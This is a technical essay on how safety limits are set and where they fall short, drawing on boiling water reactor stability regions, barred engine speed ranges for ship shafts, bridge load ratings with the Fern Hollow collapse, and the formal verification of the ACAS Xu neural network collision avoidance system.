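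The NRC's inspectors measured a decay ratio of 1.06, enough to make an oscillation nearly six times larger in a minute. The same core had started up twice in the previous three weeks without trouble, although the operators had switched the pumps at higher rod lines, which are marked on the map as less stable. This time the pattern of control rods was different. The engineer directing the start-up had withdrawn rods from the centre of the core and left others in further out, so that the reactor could climb quickly to full power once the pumps were at high speed. This concentrated the power in the centre and near the bottom. The NRC's *Augmented Inspection Team (AIT) Report* (1992) gives a radial peaking factor of 1.92, meaning that the hottest fuel assembly produced 1.92 times the average power. The industry had assumed a factor of about 1.5 when calculating exclusion boundaries for reactors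 of this type.

The inspectors calculated a decay ratio of 1.05 for the rod pattern in use. A more conservative pattern at the same stage of start-up could have given the same core a ratio as low as 0.3. Mixing old and new fuel also made the core less stable, because water flowed more easily through the old assemblies and left less for the new ones, which were producing more power. A core with only one type of fuel might have been stable.

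So one point on the map could stand for a very stable reactor or an unstable one, depending on the power distribution, which the map did not show. The boundary had seemed conservative, so nobody had set limits on that distribution. The NRC had endorsed the boundaries on the assumption that the other factors important to stability stayed within their normal range, according to its *Generic Letter 94-02* (1994). The fuel supplier's calculations had not exposed the problem because they covered points near the edge of the region only for a core at the end of its fuel cycle with all the control rods withdrawn.

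The boundary on the map also affected how people behaved outside it. The operators told the inspectors that they thought the reactor could not become unstable there. The plant had a stability monitor, but its rules required the monitor only for planned operation inside the lower exclusion region, so nobody was watching it. Caorso had already oscillated below the 80% line in 1991, and in March 1992 the BWR Owners' Group, an association of US plant operators, had cautioned its members by letter that the boundaries were inexact. The licensed operators on shift had attended training on that letter in June, but none of them could recall it.

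### Enlarging the region and controlling the missing variable

An engineer who finds that a boundary leaves out a variable can enlarge the closed region to cover every plausible value of that variable, or keep the region and limit the variable. Enlarging the region is simpler for operators but may close states they need. A reactor has to pass through low flow and moderate power to start up, and it can do so safely with a sensible rod pattern.

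Washington Nuclear restarted under limits of the second kind and then ran stably. Engineers had to analyse each control rod pattern for stability beforehand, and operators could not depart from it without a new analysis. The highest power anywhere in the core had to stay below 3.4 times the average. It had reached about 3.8 times the average before the oscillations, although the plant's procedures already recommended about 3.4 for reasons unrelated to stability. The operators also had to switch the pumps below 33% power and use the stability monitor throughout the low-flow part of the start-up.

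For the industry as a whole, the BWR Owners' Group (1994) combined both remedies. Its new guidelines divided the map as follows:

- **Scram region:** below 40% flow and above the 100% rod line. Operators must scram at once.
- **Exit region:** below 45% flow and above the 80% rod line, outside the scram region. Operators may not enter deliberately and must leave immediately if they find themselves there.
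- **Controlled entry region:** below 40% flow and above the 70% rod line, outside the other two. Operators may enter deliberately only with an approved stability control in place, such as a limit on where in the core boiling begins or a working stability monitor.

Washington Nuclear had oscillated in what became the controlled entry region. According to the guidelines, stability at a given power and flow depends mainly on the shape of the power distribution. The guidelines also warn that the region boundaries do not provide a constant margin, and advise caution within about 5% of them in flow or rod line.

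### From closed regions to automatic protection

The owners' group intended these guidelines to apply only until plants installed automatic protection. Some oscillations can grow past the safety limits in about a minute, which leaves operators little time to notice and respond. Taylor (1992), in *Regulatory Actions Resulting from the Staff's Review of the Power Oscillations Event*, described the main designs for this protection to the NRC's commissioners.

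One design keeps an exclusion region and automatically inserts control rods if the reactor enters it, whether or not the power is oscillating. Grand Gulf in Mississippi and River Bend in Louisiana chose this option. As with the original map, the boundary can be wrong if the power distribution differs from what was assumed. The NRC therefore approved the method on condition that each plant's procedures keep the distribution consistent with those assumptions. Five other reactors kept a region for operators to avoid and relied on an automatic scram to stop any oscillation that began inside it.

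Utilities chose to detect and suppress oscillations at twenty-five reactors, including Washington Nuclear and both units at LaSalle. The equipment combines signals from small groups of detectors spread through the core, so that averaging across the core cannot mask an oscillation. It can trigger a scram if swings are too large or grow too fast, or if peaks recur at intervals regular enough to suggest an oscillation. The system turns on automatically when flow is below 60% and power is above 30%. Engineers have since built monitors on a similar principle for controllers that use neural networks.

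Because the equipment responds to the oscillation itself, it works without a complete list of the conditions that can cause one. The NRC therefore told plants in 1994 that once they had fully automatic protection of this kind, they could drop the procedural limits on the power distribution and the rule that operators scram by hand whenever all the pumps stop.

The system detected a real oscillation at the Perry plant in Ohio on 23 December 2004, after both recirculation pumps unexpectedly dropped to low speed. The detectors raised four alarms while the operators could see no oscillation on their own instruments, and the system scrammed the reactor nine minutes after the pumps slowed. The plant's map still had an area that operators were supposed to leave immediately, but they were slow to insert control rods, which the plant blamed on poor training and procedures. Prompt action could have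 avoided the scram, so the old instruction was still useful even though safety no longer depended on it.

Plants also need the older restrictions when the automatic system is out of service. Grand Gulf later acquired an oscillation detector, and an NRC licence condition required the plant to use backup stability measures during a fuel cycle in which the detector would display its readings but could not scram the reactor.

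Detection also depends on assumptions, because engineers must predict how close the fuel comes to its limits as an oscillation grows in order to set the trip level. The NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation for Framatome Inc. Topical Report ANP-10344P, Revision 0* explains that one such prediction fails if a single fuel channel oscillates on its own while the whole core is also oscillating. Enhanced Option III, a later version of the detection method, therefore brought back an exclusion region, in which the reactor scrams automatically before a single channel can begin to oscillate.

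## Ship shafts and road bridges: restrictions triggered by a calculation

The limits on boiling water reactors changed as operators, designers and regulators argued over what each oscillation meant. Limits on ship engines and road bridges follow more directly from a calculation. An engineer calculates a stress or load capacity and compares it with a threshold in the rules. If the stress is too high or the capacity too low, the restriction applies, and nobody has to decide whether the individual case warrants it. The bridge rules also set deadlines for imposing the restriction.

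### Engine speeds that a ship may only pass through

A ship's diesel engine turns the propeller shaft in pulses, one each time a cylinder fires. The shaft behaves like a spring with a heavy weight at each end, so it has a natural frequency at which it twists back and forth. If the pulses arrive at that frequency, each one adds to the motion left by the last, and the twisting becomes much larger. Engineers call this torsional resonance. One large twist does little harm, but many can start a crack and lengthen it until the shaft breaks, a process called fatigue.

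Every ship whose two-stroke engine drives the propeller directly has a resonance somewhere in its operating range, according to DNV GL's *Increased risk of shaft fatigue*. DNV GL, now DNV, is a classification society, a private body that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. Each cylinder in a two-stroke engine fires once per revolution, so a five-cylinder engine running at 60 rpm fires five times per second. If the shaft's natural twisting frequency is also five cycles per second, the shaft resonates at that speed.

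The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) limits the resulting stress in its requirement M68. For speeds below 90% of the engine's rated speed, IACS's *Dimensions of propulsion shafts and their permissible torsional vibration stresses* (2015) gives this limit for continuous running, in N/mm²:

(σ + 160)/18 × k × s × (3 − 2r²)

Here σ is the tensile strength of the steel and r is the engine speed divided by the rated speed. The shape factor k is 1.0 for a plain shaft and as low as 0.3 for one with a lengthwise slot, and the size factor s is smaller for thicker shafts.

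Suppose the five-cylinder engine is rated at 100 rpm and drives a plain shaft 500 mm thick, made of steel with a strength of 600 N/mm². At 60 rpm the continuous limit on stress is 42.2 × 1.0 × 0.618 × 2.28, or about 60 N/mm². If the engineers calculate a stress of 86 N/mm² at that speed, the ship must have a barred speed range, which the crew may cross but not stay in. While they cross it, the stress in a plain shaft may reach 1.7 times the continuous limit, here about 101 N/mm². If the stress is higher than that, the design is unacceptable however quickly the crew cross the range.

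The usual formula for the barred range runs from 16c/(18 − r) to (18 − r)c/16, where c is the resonant speed and r is that speed divided by the rated speed. With c = 60 rpm and r = 0.6, the range is 960/17.4 = 55.2 rpm to 17.4 × 60/16 = 65.3 rpm. Engineers may use this shortcut only if the stress at both ends of the range is below the continuous limit. The range must in any case cover every speed at which the stress is too high, with an allowance for tachometer error.

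Individual societies can be stricter. The Croatian Register of Shipping's *Rules for the Classification of Ships* (2026) use the same formula but add 3% of rated speed at each end, which would widen this range to about 52 to 68 rpm. The shipyard must mark the range on the tachometer and measure the vibration during sea trials. If the measured natural frequency differs from the calculated one by more than 5%, the engineers must correct the calculation.

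IACS does not accept a barred range above 80% of rated speed in normal operation. For this engine, the formula would put the top of the range above 80 rpm if resonance occurred above about 74 rpm. The designers would then have to move the resonance, perhaps by making the shaft more flexible or adding a cylinder. With six cylinders and the same natural frequency, resonance would occur at 50 rpm. IACS therefore accepts a barred range only at speeds the ship can do without. The rule is less strict when one cylinder misfires, but a ship with a single engine must still be able to navigate safely.

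### When ships began to cross slowly

M68 defines the edges of the barred range precisely, but requires only that ships cross it "rapidly". That was enough while engines had plenty of spare power. In 2013 the International Maritime Organization introduced an efficiency index to reduce new ships' carbon dioxide emissions, and designers responded with less powerful engines and larger propellers. Leontopoulos (2018), who worked for ABS, another classification society, writes in *Finding a workaround* that crossings used to take a few seconds, but that a growing number of operators were reporting unacceptably long ones. He adds that owners had no official guidance on the problem.

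DNV GL found that slow crossings of the barred speed range increased the risk of shaft fatigue and could in some cases break the propulsion line. Bulk carriers and tankers with five-cylinder engines were typical of the ships at risk. In July 2018, DNV GL added to its rules a maximum crossing time calculated from the stress in the shaft, and required the shipyard to check the time at sea. It also required 10% spare engine power at the top of the barred range so that the ship could accelerate out of it.

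DNV GL based the time limit on a 25-year service life with ten crossings a week, or about 13,000 crossings. The shaft in the example is at about 85% of its permitted crossing stress, so with some common types of coupling it is allowed 26 seconds for each crossing. At five twists a second, 13,000 such crossings would subject it to about 1.7 million large twists over its life. If the ship were left running at 60 rpm, the shaft would reach the same number in less than four days.

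As with the reactors' power-flow map, the boundary had left out a variable that mattered, in this case time. The original rule mentioned time but gave no number for it. The omission became dangerous only when ship design changed for unrelated reasons.

### How engineers rate a bridge

US federal rules require a load rating for every public road bridge, which is a calculation of the weight it can safely carry. The Washington State Department of Transportation's manual, WSDOT's *Bridge Design Manual* (2025), gives the standard equation. For a steel bridge with no permanent loads other than its own weight and the road surface, it becomes:

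RF = (C − 1.25D − 1.5W) / (f × T × (1 + I))

RF is the rating factor. C is the capacity of the part under study, such as its resistance to bending. D and W are the effects of the structure's weight and of the road surface, and T is the effect of a particular truck. The factor f allows for uncertainty about traffic, and I allows for the jolt of a moving vehicle. The numerator is the capacity left for traffic, and the denominator is the capacity the truck requires. Each load is multiplied by a safety factor.

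A rating factor below 1 means the bridge cannot carry the truck being rated with the required safety factors. If this is true of any truck that may legally use the road, the owner must restrict the load, usually by posting a weight limit at the bridge.

*Bridge Load Rating and Posting* (2018), a Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) guide for local governments, describes two levels of caution at which engineers can calculate the factor. The inventory level is the load a bridge can carry regularly, and the operating level is the most it may carry at all. In the guide's example, a county bridge is rated for semi-trailers at 38 tons at the inventory level and 64 tons at the operating level. Only the operating level triggers a weight limit under this method, so a bridge can fall short of the more cautious inventory standard and stay open to every legal truck.

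### From corrosion to a weight limit

For example, one girder of a 60-foot steel bridge might resist a bending moment of 700 foot-tons when new. The structure's weight produces 200 foot-tons and the asphalt 40. A three-axle truck at its usual legal limit of 25 tons adds 200. Fewer than 1,000 trucks a day use the road, so f is 1.3, and the surface is slightly uneven, so I is 20%. The rating factor is (700 − 250 − 60)/(1.3 × 200 × 1.2) = 390/312, or 1.25, so the bridge needs no weight limit.

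Years later, inspectors find that corrosion has reduced the girder's strength by 10%, to 630, and they classify its condition as poor. Washington's manual multiplies the capacity of a member in poor condition by 0.85, which leaves 535.5. The rating factor is now (535.5 − 250 − 60)/312, or 0.72. Multiplying this by the truck's weight, as in Florida's *Bridge Load Rating Manual* (FDOT, 2019), gives a rated capacity of 18 tons. An owner who posts the rated capacity would put that figure on the sign, although posting practice varies by state.

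Section 650.313 of the federal highway regulations (eCFR, *Inspection procedures*) requires engineers to finish a new rating within three months of identifying a change that calls for one. The owner must post a load limit as soon as possible, and no later than 30 days after the rating shows that one is needed. The owner must close a bridge that can carry less than 3 tons, and any bridge that meets the criteria for closure must be closed immediately. Some states set shorter deadlines. FHWA's *Advances in State Bridge Load Rating Processes and Practices* (2024) reports that Idaho allows ten days to post a limit and two days to close a bridge.

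### What crossing the threshold proves

Under these deadlines, 25-ton trucks could legally use the corroded bridge for about four months after the inspection. This delay can be defended because a rating factor of 0.72 proves only that the bridge has lost part of its safety margin, not that the next 25-ton truck would bring it down. Without the safety factors and the reduction for poor condition, the girder has 630 − 240 = 390 foot-tons to spare, and a 25-ton truck uses 240 of them, including the jolt. On this best estimate, a truck would have to weigh about 41 tons to load the girder to its full strength.

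A failure certificate for the bridge would need the opposite assumptions, with the greatest plausible strength and the smallest plausible load. If the girder might be 10% stronger than calculated, and a slow truck might cause no jolt, the calculation predicts certain failure only above about 57 tons, and only if the neighbouring girders cannot take over some of the load. The range of weights banned by the posted 18-ton limit therefore over-approximates the failure region, and the calculation does not settle whether a 30-ton truck would cause failure.

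The example girder would also reach the closure threshold, a rated capacity of 3 tons, when the best estimate is that it could still hold a truck of nearly 18 tons. By then it would have lost about 42% of its original strength. The ship's shaft may crack if the engine keeps running at a speed where stress exceeds the continuous limit. IACS set that limit for well over ten million vibrations, and the example shaft would take 23 days at 60 rpm to reach ten million.

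These margins are reasonable because the inputs are uncertain and an error can kill people. FHWA's guide states that exceeding a posted limit greatly increases the chance of permanent damage and collapse. Engineers also have few chances to check a calculation against how the bridge actually performs. Load tests allow this, but FHWA's 2024 report describes them as uncommon, partly because of their cost.

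A rating factor above 1 does not prove a bridge safe either. Washington's ratings normally cover only the parts above the column tops, and for steel bridges they leave out fatigue, which the ship rule is designed to control.

### Cross quickly, carry less or close

The restrictions differ because shafts and bridges fail in different ways. The usual method of estimating fatigue in a shaft treats damage at a given stress as proportional to the number of vibrations. Halving the time spent passing through the barred speed range therefore halves the estimated damage, and the crew can still use the speeds on either side. A bridge can collapse under a single heavy truck, and driving across faster would not help, so the useful limit is on weight.

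A weight limit can also apply to only one type of vehicle. In another example from FHWA's guide, an inspector finds that a member of a county truss bridge has lost 15% of its cross-section to corrosion. The consulting engineer calculates a rating factor of 0.85 for tractors pulling loaded grain carts, which often weigh more than 40 tons, and recommends a limit only for those vehicles. Ordinary trucks can still cross, and the county manager finds another route for the farmers before the harvest.

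Closure is appropriate when a lower weight limit would no longer be useful. Three tons is little more than a large pickup weighs, and few people driving one would expect a weight limit to apply to them. FHWA's 2024 report notes that owners may close a bridge at a higher threshold, depending on its traffic, how likely overweight vehicles are and whether anyone can enforce the limit.

### The Fern Hollow Bridge

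An automatic trigger prevents an owner from arguing that a particular bridge deserves an exception, but engineers still have to judge how much steel remains, how thick the asphalt is and how the structure carries its load. In the example, doubling the thickness of the asphalt would cut the rated capacity from 18 tons to 13.

On 28 January 2022 the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh fell about 100 feet into a park, with a bus and four cars on it. A corroded steel plate in one of its legs had failed after the city neglected repairs inspectors had repeatedly recommended since 2005. NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) found that the 2014 load rating had overestimated the bridge's capacity. The asphalt was nearly twice as thick as the inspection reports indicated. The engineers had also used the wrong factor to estimate how well the legs would resist buckling, and had not properly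 accounted for the local loss of steel. Without these three errors, the rating would have required the city to close the bridge.

The bridge instead had a posted limit of 26 tons, which even its inspectors exceeded. Each year they examined its underside from a bucket attached to a truck at least six tons over the limit, according to Pittsburgh Union Progress' *Nobody looks good many entities failed before the Fern Hollow Bridge did* (2024). One inspector said his firm never got a city permit because the state had told it the truck was acceptable. The bridge held under the truck, so exceeding the limit did not make collapse certain, but those crossings did not show that the bridge was safe.

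## A neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions: proved unsafe, then proved safe in narrower conditions

Engineers can check whether a computer program fails in a suspect case by running it on that case. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that a set of neural networks would always steer a drone clear of other aircraft. Within a minute, their search found an encounter in which the drone came within 500 feet of another aircraft. They then proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 feet per second or more, but only for an altered version of the system.

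### A lookup table compressed into 45 networks

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS Xu is a newer system for drones that can also direct turns. Once a second, the part that handles turns issues one of five advisories:

- clear of conflict, which requires no action
- a weak left or weak right turn, at 1.5 degrees per second
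- a strong left or strong right turn, at 3 degrees per second

The advisories come from a table that engineers computed in advance, with penalties for collisions and needless alerts. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) list the seven variables that describe an encounter in the table: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table holds a score for each advisory in each of 120 million combinations of these variables. These 600 million scores take up over 2 GB, even after the engineers thinned the table by a factor of 180. Certified aircraft computers of the time could not hold it.

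Julian and his colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It needed 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's space, but took fifty times as long to run as a table lookup. They therefore divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Only one runs at a time, and the set is slightly faster than the table.

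The researchers then compared the networks with the table in 10 million simulated encounters, with noisy sensors and varied flight paths. Their first set of 45 networks had a near-collision in 1.85 of every 10,000 encounters, against 1.47 for the table. After two changes to the training, the networks' rate fell to 1.45, slightly below that of the table they were imitating. Julian and colleagues acknowledged that simulating even millions of states cannot guarantee that the networks behave correctly in every possible state.

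### Why checking the networks alone is not enough

Researchers first looked for such a guarantee in the networks themselves. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that can prove statements about a network's output over a whole range of inputs, for example that the network will choose a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for such programs. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that several tools settled typical checks on them in under ten seconds, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still uses them as a benchmark.

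Engineers call these checks open-loop because they cover one output at one moment. But whether two aircraft collide depends on how the drone moves in response, what the network outputs a second later, and so on for a minute or more. In one encounter that Bak and Tran found, the drone began turning as soon as the intruder came into range, so it would have passed a check that required a turn, but it still had a near-collision less than a minute later.

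An open-loop check can also flag an advisory that does no harm, because the next one may correct it. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) reports thousands of unsafe advisories in similar networks for climbing and descending, but later advisories may correct some of them. To find out whether aircraft collide, an analyst has to follow the networks and the aircraft together, as a closed loop.

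### Working backward from every near-collision

Bak and Tran made the drone's task easy. They assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the drone knows the intruder's exact position, follows every advisory immediately and precisely, and keeps its own speed constant. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is inactive. A near-collision occurs if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left. The drone may fly at any speed from 100 to 1,200 ft/s, and the intruder at any speed up to 1,200 ft/s.

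This still leaves infinitely many encounters. Bak and Tran reduced them to a finite number by rounding the state of the two aircraft to a grid before passing it to the network, a step called quantization. The aircraft still move continuously, but every state within a grid cell produces the same advisory, so running the network once gives the advisory for the whole cell, with no need to analyse the network's internal workings.

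The search then works as follows:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small cells. Only relative position matters, so the intruder can always be at the same point, flying east. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, there are 4 cells for the drone's position, 11 for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for the drone's heading. Multiplying by five previous advisories and two vertical situations (level, or closing in height) gives 1,267,200 cells.
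2. Take one cell and move both aircraft back by one second, undoing the turn that the last advisory required. This gives the exact set of states the aircraft could have come from.
3. Lay the grid over that set and run the network on each grid cell it touches. Keep the cells where the network outputs the advisory assumed in step 2, and discard the others. Any of five networks might have been running, depending on the advisory before that, so try all five.
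4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on whatever is left. If nothing is left, no encounter can end in the near-collision cell. If some of the remaining states are more than 60,760 feet apart, the rounded system can get from a permitted start to a near-collision.
5. Pick one such start and replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft again come too close, this is a counterexample for the original system. If they don't, halve one of the grid spacings and search again.

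In the paper's illustration of step 3, the earlier set touches nine grid cells. The network outputs the required advisory in eight of them, so the search drops the ninth and follows each of the eight back separately.

This is backward reachability for the installed controller, because the search keeps a state only if the networks' own advisories lead from it to the near-collision.

### What the theorems guarantee

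Bak and Tran prove in their soundness theorem that the rounded system is safe if the search finds no starting state for any near-collision cell. Any path to a near-collision must end in one of these cells, so the search would have traced it back to its start.

Bak and Tran's completeness theorem states that repeatedly refining the grid will either prove the rounded system safe or find a failing run of the original system. As they point out, the procedure stops once the rounded system is proved safe on some grid, although the original networks may still steer a drone into a collision.

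The proof of completeness considers a small ball of starting states that all receive the same sequence of advisories and all end in near-collisions. Each second of flight under a known advisory is an invertible linear transformation, so the ball becomes a region of near-collisions with nonzero volume. A fine enough grid has a cell entirely inside this region, and tracing back from that cell leads into the ball. If the failing starting states are isolated points, the procedure still ends in theory, but perhaps only when the grid is as fine as the computer's arithmetic.

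Both theorems cover near-collisions only at whole seconds. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 ft/s, approach each other at 2,400 ft/s, so the intruder crosses the 1,000-foot-wide circle around the drone in 0.42 seconds. They could collide between two checks without being detected. This gap weakens a proof of safety but not a counterexample, because aircraft found too close at a whole second are too close. Bak and Tran suggest closing the gap by enlarging the sets of states to cover the time between checks.

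### Collisions in under a minute

On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a failing encounter in less than a minute, even with the coarse grid. The original networks failed too when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. The paper describes four counterexamples in detail:

| Drone's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Length of encounter | What happened |
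|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 s | The drone turned as soon as the intruder was in range, and the two came within 309 feet |
| 114 | 1,100 | 61 s | The drone was clear of the intruder's path, turned back into it, and came within 254 feet |
| 964 | 1,198 | 75 s | The drone kept turning right in the final seconds and was 498.5 feet away when vertical separation ran out |
| 111 | 390 | 159 s | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the near-collision |

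In the second encounter, the intruder approaches from behind. The starting positions and speeds imply that the aircraft would have missed each other by about 4,250 feet if the drone had flown straight. Instead, the system issued right-turn advisories for 54 seconds and turned the drone almost 90 degrees. Starting early is defensible in a system meant for intruders that may manoeuvre. When the first advisory came, the intruder was still 54,500 feet away and could have closed the 4,250-foot gap by turning about four degrees. But the drone turned toward the intruder's path and kept turning until it was in that path, which is much harder to defend.

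In the fourth encounter, the advisory switched sides at the moment when the bearing wrapped round between −180 and +180 degrees. These bearings are the same direction, but the networks receive them as two very different numbers, which probably caused the switch.

The installed controller caused at least the second of these failures, since flying straight would have avoided it. Like the car's collision at 60 m, this failure can in principle be fixed. For the first encounter, Bak and Tran suggest retraining the networks to act at longer range or adding a "do not turn" advisory.

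Many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next tried to prove safety for fast drones. With the drone at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s and a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 ft/s, the search found no path to any near-collision, which proves the rounded system safe at those speeds. The search checked 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes.

The rounded system failed at speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s. Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found an encounter in which the original networks also failed, with the drone at 964.1 ft/s. The aircraft start at different heights in this encounter; in level flight, the rounded system was safe in this speed range. The separation was 498.5 feet, only 1.5 feet too small, so a slightly looser specification would not have counted this encounter as a failure. It would still have counted the second encounter, where the separation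 was 254 feet.

### What the simulations missed

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation would have done. They simulated 1.5 million encounters under the same ideal assumptions as their proofs, matching the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. They repeated this a hundred times for each vertical situation, drawing speeds and angles evenly from the whole operating range.

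In level flight, a batch of 1.5 million runs contained 17.07 near-collisions on average, or about one in every 88,000 runs. When the aircraft were also closing in height, the average fell to 0.07 per batch, because a near-collision then also required the run to start with the right time to loss of vertical separation. A team that ran one such batch would probably have seen no failures.

The simulations also gave a misleading picture of where the failures are:

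| | Simulation (150 million runs each) | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest drone in a near-collision, level flight | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
| Fastest drone in a near-collision, closing in height | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder in a near-collision, level flight | 927.6 ft/s | 390.1 ft/s |

An engineer who set a minimum speed from the simulated failures might have chosen 500 ft/s, or 600 ft/s with a generous margin. Either limit would have allowed encounters that end in near-collisions. The reactor operators' map had a similar weakness because its boundary came partly from the oscillations that people happened to see.

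Simulation estimates how often failures occur for a given mix of encounters, which a search that stops at the first failing path does not do. The estimate is reliable only if the mix resembles real traffic, which is not spread evenly over every speed and angle. The original evaluation used more realistic encounters with sensor noise, but it could not show whether the noise or the networks had caused a particular near-collision. Bak and Tran removed the noise, so the failures in their runs come from the system itself.

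### Flying only above 1,000 ft/s

The operating restriction that the results seem to suggest, using the system only when the drone is flying faster than 1,000 ft/s, would be almost useless in practice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the aviation standards for these systems cap ground speed at 600 knots, or about 1,013 ft/s. The permitted band would therefore be less than 8 knots wide. The drone would need some other protection whenever it flew slower, including during takeoff and landing.

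The proof covers networks with rounded inputs, not the original networks that would fly. For the original networks, Bak and Tran report neither a proof of safety nor a counterexample at speeds above 1,000 ft/s. Adding the rounding step to the drone would make the proof apply to its networks. Bak and Tran suggest that this could appeal to certifiers, since a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, and they expect the loss of performance to usually be small.

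The rounded system's certificate would still assume perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that never changes course. These favourable assumptions are suitable for proving failure, but a proof of safety would have to cover intruders that turn, advisories that take effect late, and the time between whole seconds.

Restricting the intruder's speed would not work either. A drone operator cannot choose how fast other aircraft fly, and Bak and Tran found a failure with the intruder flying at only 390 ft/s.

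A rule that considers both aircraft's speeds is more promising, because it could exclude many of the failures without grounding every slow drone. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proves that HorizontalCAS, a simplified open-source relative of ACAS Xu, avoids collisions. According to Bak and Tran, that proof fixed the drone's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185, and took 227 hours of processor time. They checked the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds, and the rounded version passed in about a minute, so low speed alone does not make the system fail. In all four encounters in the table of counterexamples, the intruder is faster than the drone, but nobody has shown that the system is safe against every slower intruder.

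A drone can also use such a boundary during flight, because it can measure the intruder's speed and hand over to another controller. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) proposed such a handover in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. They analysed the ACAS Xu networks in continuous time, with no gaps between checks, for a drone flying at 700 ft/s and an intruder flying at 600 ft/s that is first detected 8,000 feet away. They divided the starting states into 198,764 cells and, after 12 days of computing, had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states.

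The remaining 9.7% are undecided because the method over-approximates the states that the aircraft can reach. Clavière and colleagues suggest that a monitor could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter starts in an undecided state. The networks would then be used only where they are proved safe, although this would also prevent some harmless use. This approach requires a second controller that is safe in the undecided states, which their analysis does not provide.

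### A system that prevents more collisions than it causes

Many engineers would object to the specification itself. No collision avoidance system can prevent every near-collision, because a faster intruder that is trying to hit the drone can do so whatever the system advises. Engineers usually judge these systems by a risk ratio, the number of near-collisions with the system divided by the number without it in the same encounters. For version 7.1 of TCAS, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) reports a ratio of 1.59% when both aircraft follow their advisories. A system that prevents about 98% of near-collisions is worth having even if someone can construct an encounter in which it fails.

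In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) make a related objection to methods that check only whether the system can reach an unsafe state. Such methods mark the whole system as unsafe even if the chance of reaching that state is extremely low. Their method divides the states into cells, finds every advisory that the network might issue in each, and assumes the worst one, which gives an upper limit on the probability of a near-collision. This limit can support a decision to permit a system, but it cannot show that a system fails often, because the true probability may be far lower.

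Genin, Papusha and colleagues illustrate the objection with a much simpler controller in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*. They examined 185,000 critical cells, where the controller must act correctly at once to be sure of avoiding the intruder, and could prove only 21,400 safe. Over 90% of the others contained a counterexample. But only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cell.

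Bak and Tran reply with their second encounter, in which the system caused a near-collision that would not otherwise have happened. A system can cause such near-collisions and still have a low risk ratio. Suppose that, without the system, 100 out of a million encounters would end in near-collisions. If the system prevents 90 of these but causes 20 new ones, the total falls to 30. The risk ratio is then 30%, even though the system caused two-thirds of the near-collisions that remain.

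Engineers have long tracked this difference. Drumm (1996) describes an evaluation of TCAS that compared each encounter with how it would have unfolded without the system. The comparison separated near-collisions that TCAS failed to prevent from those it caused.

Fixing a failure that a collision-avoidance system itself causes can be hard, as it was with TCAS. Kuchar (2006) examined encounters in which two aircraft are already close and converging slowly. The system's estimate of the time to collision could lead it to issue advisories at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, causing a near-collision. Proposed changes to the formula greatly improved some of these encounters, but the overall risk ratio did not support adopting them. Kuchar still considered the weakness a concern.

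TCAS also sometimes failed to reverse an advisory that had become dangerous. According to MITRE, a reversal might have avoided a near-collision in Japan and the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany. Engineers wrote version 7.1 partly to correct this fault, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested it on more than eight million simulated encounters. The US had required TCAS on larger airliners since 1993, and regulators fixed the system without withdrawing it.

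The risk ratio is the better guide to whether an aircraft should carry a collision avoidance system at all, but it does not justify leaving the system in charge in encounters where it is known to cause collisions, if a better response is available. Restricting the system only in those encounters would also lower the overall risk. That requires knowing how far the failures extend, however, and Kuchar's case shows that a remedy for one group of encounters may not reduce the overall risk.

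### A research prototype and its successors

Bak and Tran's result concerns networks that researchers trained to imitate an early prototype of ACAS Xu. EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, has since published a standard for the system (EUROCAE, 2020), and the counterexamples prove nothing about equipment built to that standard. The networks were a research prototype, so no one had to ground aircraft because of the result.

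Researchers have since looked for ways to use such networks without trusting them in every situation. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* combines neural networks with a lookup table, and Christensen and colleagues developed this idea into a method called a Safety Net. They compared the networks for HorizontalCAS with the original table at every point of its grid, and stored the correct advisory in a list wherever a network was wrong. In operation, a program checks the list first and runs the network only if the situation is not on it. The networks were right at 99.65% of the points on average. The networks and the list together take up less than 5 MB, compared with at least 4 GB for a full ACAS X table.

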